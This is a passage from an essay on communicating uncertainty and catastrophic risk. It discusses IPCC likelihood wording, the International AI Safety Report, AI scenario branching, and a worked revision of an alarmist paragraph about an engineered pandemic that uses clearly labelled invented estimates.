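4. State how good the evidence is, for example by giving the size of the sample.
5. Inoculate readers against misinformation by correcting likely misconceptions in advance.

The third and fourth rules are easy to confuse. Two forecasters might both say "between 2% and 8%", one after studying hundreds of past outbreaks and the other after asking three colleagues. New evidence should change the second estimate much more, so readers need to know what each estimate is based on.

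The second rule is hard to apply to existential risk because specialists disagree about how well the evidence supports each view. A writer can at least report how many specialists hold each one. If eleven of twelve specialists put a risk below 1% and one puts it at 30%, "estimates range up to 30%" is true but misleading.

The fifth rule can conflict with the first. Correcting the myth that engineered viruses always kill their hosts too quickly to spread will make readers more worried, while correcting the myth that every laboratory accident starts an epidemic will reassure them. An author who corrects only one of these myths is subtly persuading readers. Interviews also help here because they show which mistakes readers actually make.

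*Matthias Egger*, a column by the president of Switzerland's National Research Council, contrasts the five rules with earlier tips that encouraged scientists to tell a good story. Scenario writers can't avoid telling stories, so they need further safeguards.

### The IPCC's words and its governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its authors may report what a carbon tax would do to emissions, but not that a government should adopt one. They express likelihood in standard phrases:

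| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each phrase conveyed. Readers' answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean much less certain than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more probable. Giving them the IPCC's table of what each phrase means didn't correct this. Printing the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. The researchers later found the same pattern in many countries and languages.

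The scale is also too coarse at the low end for catastrophes, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. In the earlier example, an analyst who counted only people now alive should warn of extinction when the probability exceeds about 1 in 800, so she couldn't tell from the phrase whether to warn. A 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die would be "very unlikely", which sounds safe to ignore. Writers describing rare disasters should give the number and can usually leave out the phrase.

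Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and every sentence needs a consensus. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. Governments find it hard to disown the findings later because they have agreed to the wording. But a government can also object to a true sentence because it is inconvenient. In 2014 delegates removed figures from one summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income, though the material stayed in the full report. The procedure therefore protects fairly well against overstatement but less well against omission.

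### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a comparable body of evidence on general-purpose AI. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. Unlike at the IPCC, governments could not strike out sentences, but none of them has agreed to the text either.

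The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, or of any other contributor or government. The disclaimer is useful because Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and readers might otherwise look for the letter's conclusions in the report.

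The disclaimer also makes it harder to see who disagrees about what. Reviewers from companies, civil society and governments commented on drafts, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". On the largest open question, the writers say in the summary that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically. All the reviewers could probably accept that sentence, but a minister who has to plan for one of the three learns little from it. Bengio and colleagues seem to have noticed the problem, since they drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts in this edition.

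A report that takes no position on policy can still be disputed for its choice of subject. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. It explains that other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, deal with broader concerns. Someone worried mainly about biased hiring software could still fairly object that the narrower scope makes AI's newest dangers look like its most important ones.

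A reader who fears those dangers could make the opposite complaint. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench useless rules and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. It doesn't say when waiting becomes the worse mistake. Without recommending anything, it could have stated how bad a missed danger would have to be, compared with a needless rule, for early action to make sense at a given probability.

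### Branches, labels and conditions in scenarios

*AI 2027* drew complaints because it had only two endings and because its authors used a footnote to say they hoped it wouldn't come true. Authors can avoid the first problem by publishing more branches, if they choose them systematically. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, started its AI scenarios with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree on binding limits. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

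Each of these judgements shapes what readers see. For example, the team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. It also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A reader who sees downloadable models lead to disaster in every branch might conclude that they always do. The Centre deserves credit for publishing its reasons, but a reader who goes straight to the stories won't see them.

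Authors should therefore give each branch a probability, or say that they can't, and include a line for everything else. If three branches have chances of 15%, 10% and 5%, a fourth line reading "something else: 70%" stops readers from assuming that one of the three must happen. Without probabilities, readers may treat the three as equally likely.

The numbers belong at the start of each branch, because many people don't read to the end. Riley and colleagues modelled what would happen to users of paint stripper who followed only the first five items on the label. One of the six labels they compared would have given these users much more useful safety advice than the other five.

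People can misinterpret even a prominent disclaimer. A court required sellers of dietary supplements to state that the FDA had not approved the product. According to the FDA guide, some people took this as a sign of hostility to alternative medicine, while others thought the product was so effective that the agency tolerated its side effects. "This is not a recommendation" may confuse readers similarly. An author could instead write, "I think this is the most likely result if no treaty is signed. I would prefer a treaty." She should then ask a few people what they think she wants.

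That wording also states a condition. The author can state one at each decision point in a scenario, as Jessica suggested for *AI 2027*, and give the probability of the outcome under each choice.

### An alarming paragraph, revised

The following paragraph is invented, as are all the estimates in the revisions.

> Sooner or later, an engineered virus will escape from a laboratory. Within weeks the hospitals will collapse, and 800 million people will choke to death while politicians dither. Experts warn that the danger is growing by the day. Governments must license every laboratory that alters dangerous viruses now, before it is too late.

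**Naming the event and its probability.** The opening sentence may well be true, since even a harmless escape would count, but the author then treats any escape as a catastrophe. A revised opening reads: "There is about a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill at least a tenth of the world's population before 2101, and a 95% chance that this won't happen." Readers can now tell what the author is claiming, and the estimate includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The revision loses the original's momentum and its picture of how the disaster begins. An author who wants to keep the laboratory story can put it in a separate box labelled as one possible route.

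**A writer can show where the number comes from.** Suppose twelve specialists gave estimates from 0.5% to 20%, with a median of 5%, and nine of the estimates were above 1%. The minister with the 1% threshold can see from that count, but not from the range alone, that most of the specialists are above it. She should also know that they relied on judgement, because no engineered pandemic on this scale has ever happened. Some readers will find this detail dull and stop reading.

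**A death toll is easier to grasp as a share of the population.** The revision therefore adds that 800 million is a tenth of today's 8 billion people. "Choke to death" can go, because it would not help anyone choose between policies, but the sentence about hospitals is informative and should stay in a plainer form. The fraction is still abstract, and a reader may understand it without taking in that the dead would probably include people she knows.

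Even a simple count of losses depends on a choice of measure. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, points out that counting deaths and counting lost years of life can rank dangers differently. If one disease kills 100 people who would have lived another 10 years, and another kills 40 who would have lived another 60, the first causes more deaths, but the second takes away more years of life (2,400 compared with 1,000). The author should say which measure she is using. She should also avoid saying that the risk is smaller than some familiar one. Fischhoff reports that people dislike such comparisons, often with good reason, since they may accept the familiar risk for its benefits.

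**A claimed trend needs evidence.** "Growing by the day" suggests that somebody measures the danger daily. If the twelve specialists weren't asked about a trend, the writer has to cut the sentence, even though the paragraph becomes less urgent, because nothing supported that urgency.

**Writers can list responses with their drawbacks.** The original ends with an order, and deleting it would leave readers with a threat and nothing to do about it, which can make them turn away from the subject. It is better to say that licensing might lower the chance from 5% to 4% but would slow vaccine research, and that stockpiling protective masks might reduce deaths without making a pandemic less likely. Fischhoff, looking back at early warnings about climate change, thinks scientists overcomplicated the problem and oversimplified the solution. He quotes the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, who complained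 that anyone who accepted the problem had to accept the solution as well. Whether or not that complaint was fair, a reader who dislikes licences has less reason to reject the 5% if masks are also on the list.

The author should test the wording of these options too. "From 5% to 4%" and "by a fifth" describe the same reduction, but the second sounds larger. In Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*, Fischhoff describes a study in which most people preferred a vaccine that completely protected them against one of two strains of a disease to one that gave 50% protection against both. The overall chance of getting sick was the same with either vaccine.

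**Turn the order into conditional advice.** By the earlier calculation, licensing would avert 8 million expected deaths, so the author can tell readers exactly what the choice depends on. The paragraph now reads:

> Twelve specialists estimated the chance that an engineered pandemic will kill at least a tenth of the world's population before 2101. Their median estimate was 5%, which leaves a 95% chance that this won't happen. The estimates ran from 0.5% to 20%, and nine were above 1%. They rest on judgement, because no engineered pandemic on this scale has happened. A tenth of today's population is 800 million people, and most countries' hospitals could not treat all the sick. Licensing every laboratory that alters dangerous viruses might lower the chance to 4%, but would slow vaccine research. On average, licensing would save lives only if the delay caused fewer than 8 million deaths by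 2101. Stockpiling masks might save lives in a pandemic but would not prevent one.

Readers no longer learn what the author would do, and those who trust her judgement may want to know. She can give her opinion under a separate heading, so that readers can reject it and keep the facts. The advice also assumes that the only goal is to save as many lives as possible. Someone who thinks preventing one enormous disaster matters more than preventing the same number of deaths spread over decades could favour licences even if the delay led to 10 million deaths.

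The revision is more than twice as long as the original, which would have fitted into Schneider's twenty-second television spot. A short version might be: "There is about a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity this century. Licensing laboratories might cut that to 4% but would slow vaccine research." This leaves out the masks and the disagreement among specialists, so a writer who uses it should also say where to find the rest.

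### When a calm tone misleads

Some people will ignore a fire warning given in a flat voice. Readers also take cues from an author's tone, and if she describes 800 million deaths without emotion, they may reasonably infer that she isn't worried. On this view, the revised paragraph is as slanted as the original, but in the opposite direction. Caution can add to the effect. Fischhoff lists "conservative" estimates and the exclusion of questionable data among the practices that can bias climate science, and a flat tone makes the resulting understatement harder to notice.

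No tone is neutral, as the objection says, and alarm also misleads people because it doesn't tell them whether the speaker thinks a disaster is likely or merely terrible. In October 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed experts about a strain of bird flu. Most public health experts put the chance that it would start to spread efficiently between people within three years at about 10%. Technology experts, whom Fischhoff calls as smart a lay audience as one could imagine, gave higher figures. He thinks they had probably noticed how concerned the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high.

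The health experts had good reason to be concerned about a 10% chance of a pandemic. They expected the disease to kill 15% of the people who caught it. If a quarter of the world's 6.5 billion people had caught it, about 240 million would have died. A 10% chance of that equals 24 million expected deaths. Yet Fischhoff couldn't find the 10% figure in the extensive news coverage. When no pandemic came, people who had inferred a 70% chance from the experts' tone could conclude that the experts had been alarmist.

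Writers can therefore best answer the objection by stating the gravity in words instead of leaving readers to infer it from the tone. In the pandemic paragraph, the writer could add: "This would be the deadliest event in history. I think a 5% chance of it is far too high." The first sentence is a fact that a calm writer might have left out, and the second is openly her opinion. If she would rather not give her opinion, she could ask the twelve specialists whether they find the risk acceptable and report how many said no.

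A writer who estimates a 5% chance of a pandemic can test whether her draft is too calm or too alarming by asking readers how likely they think the pandemic is and how bad it would be. If they remember the 5% but imagine something like a severe flu season, the draft has misled them and needs stronger language. If they think the chance is 50%, it needs milder language. When there is no time to test and almost everyone wants the same outcome, as when a building is on fire, telling people to get out is better than giving them a probability.
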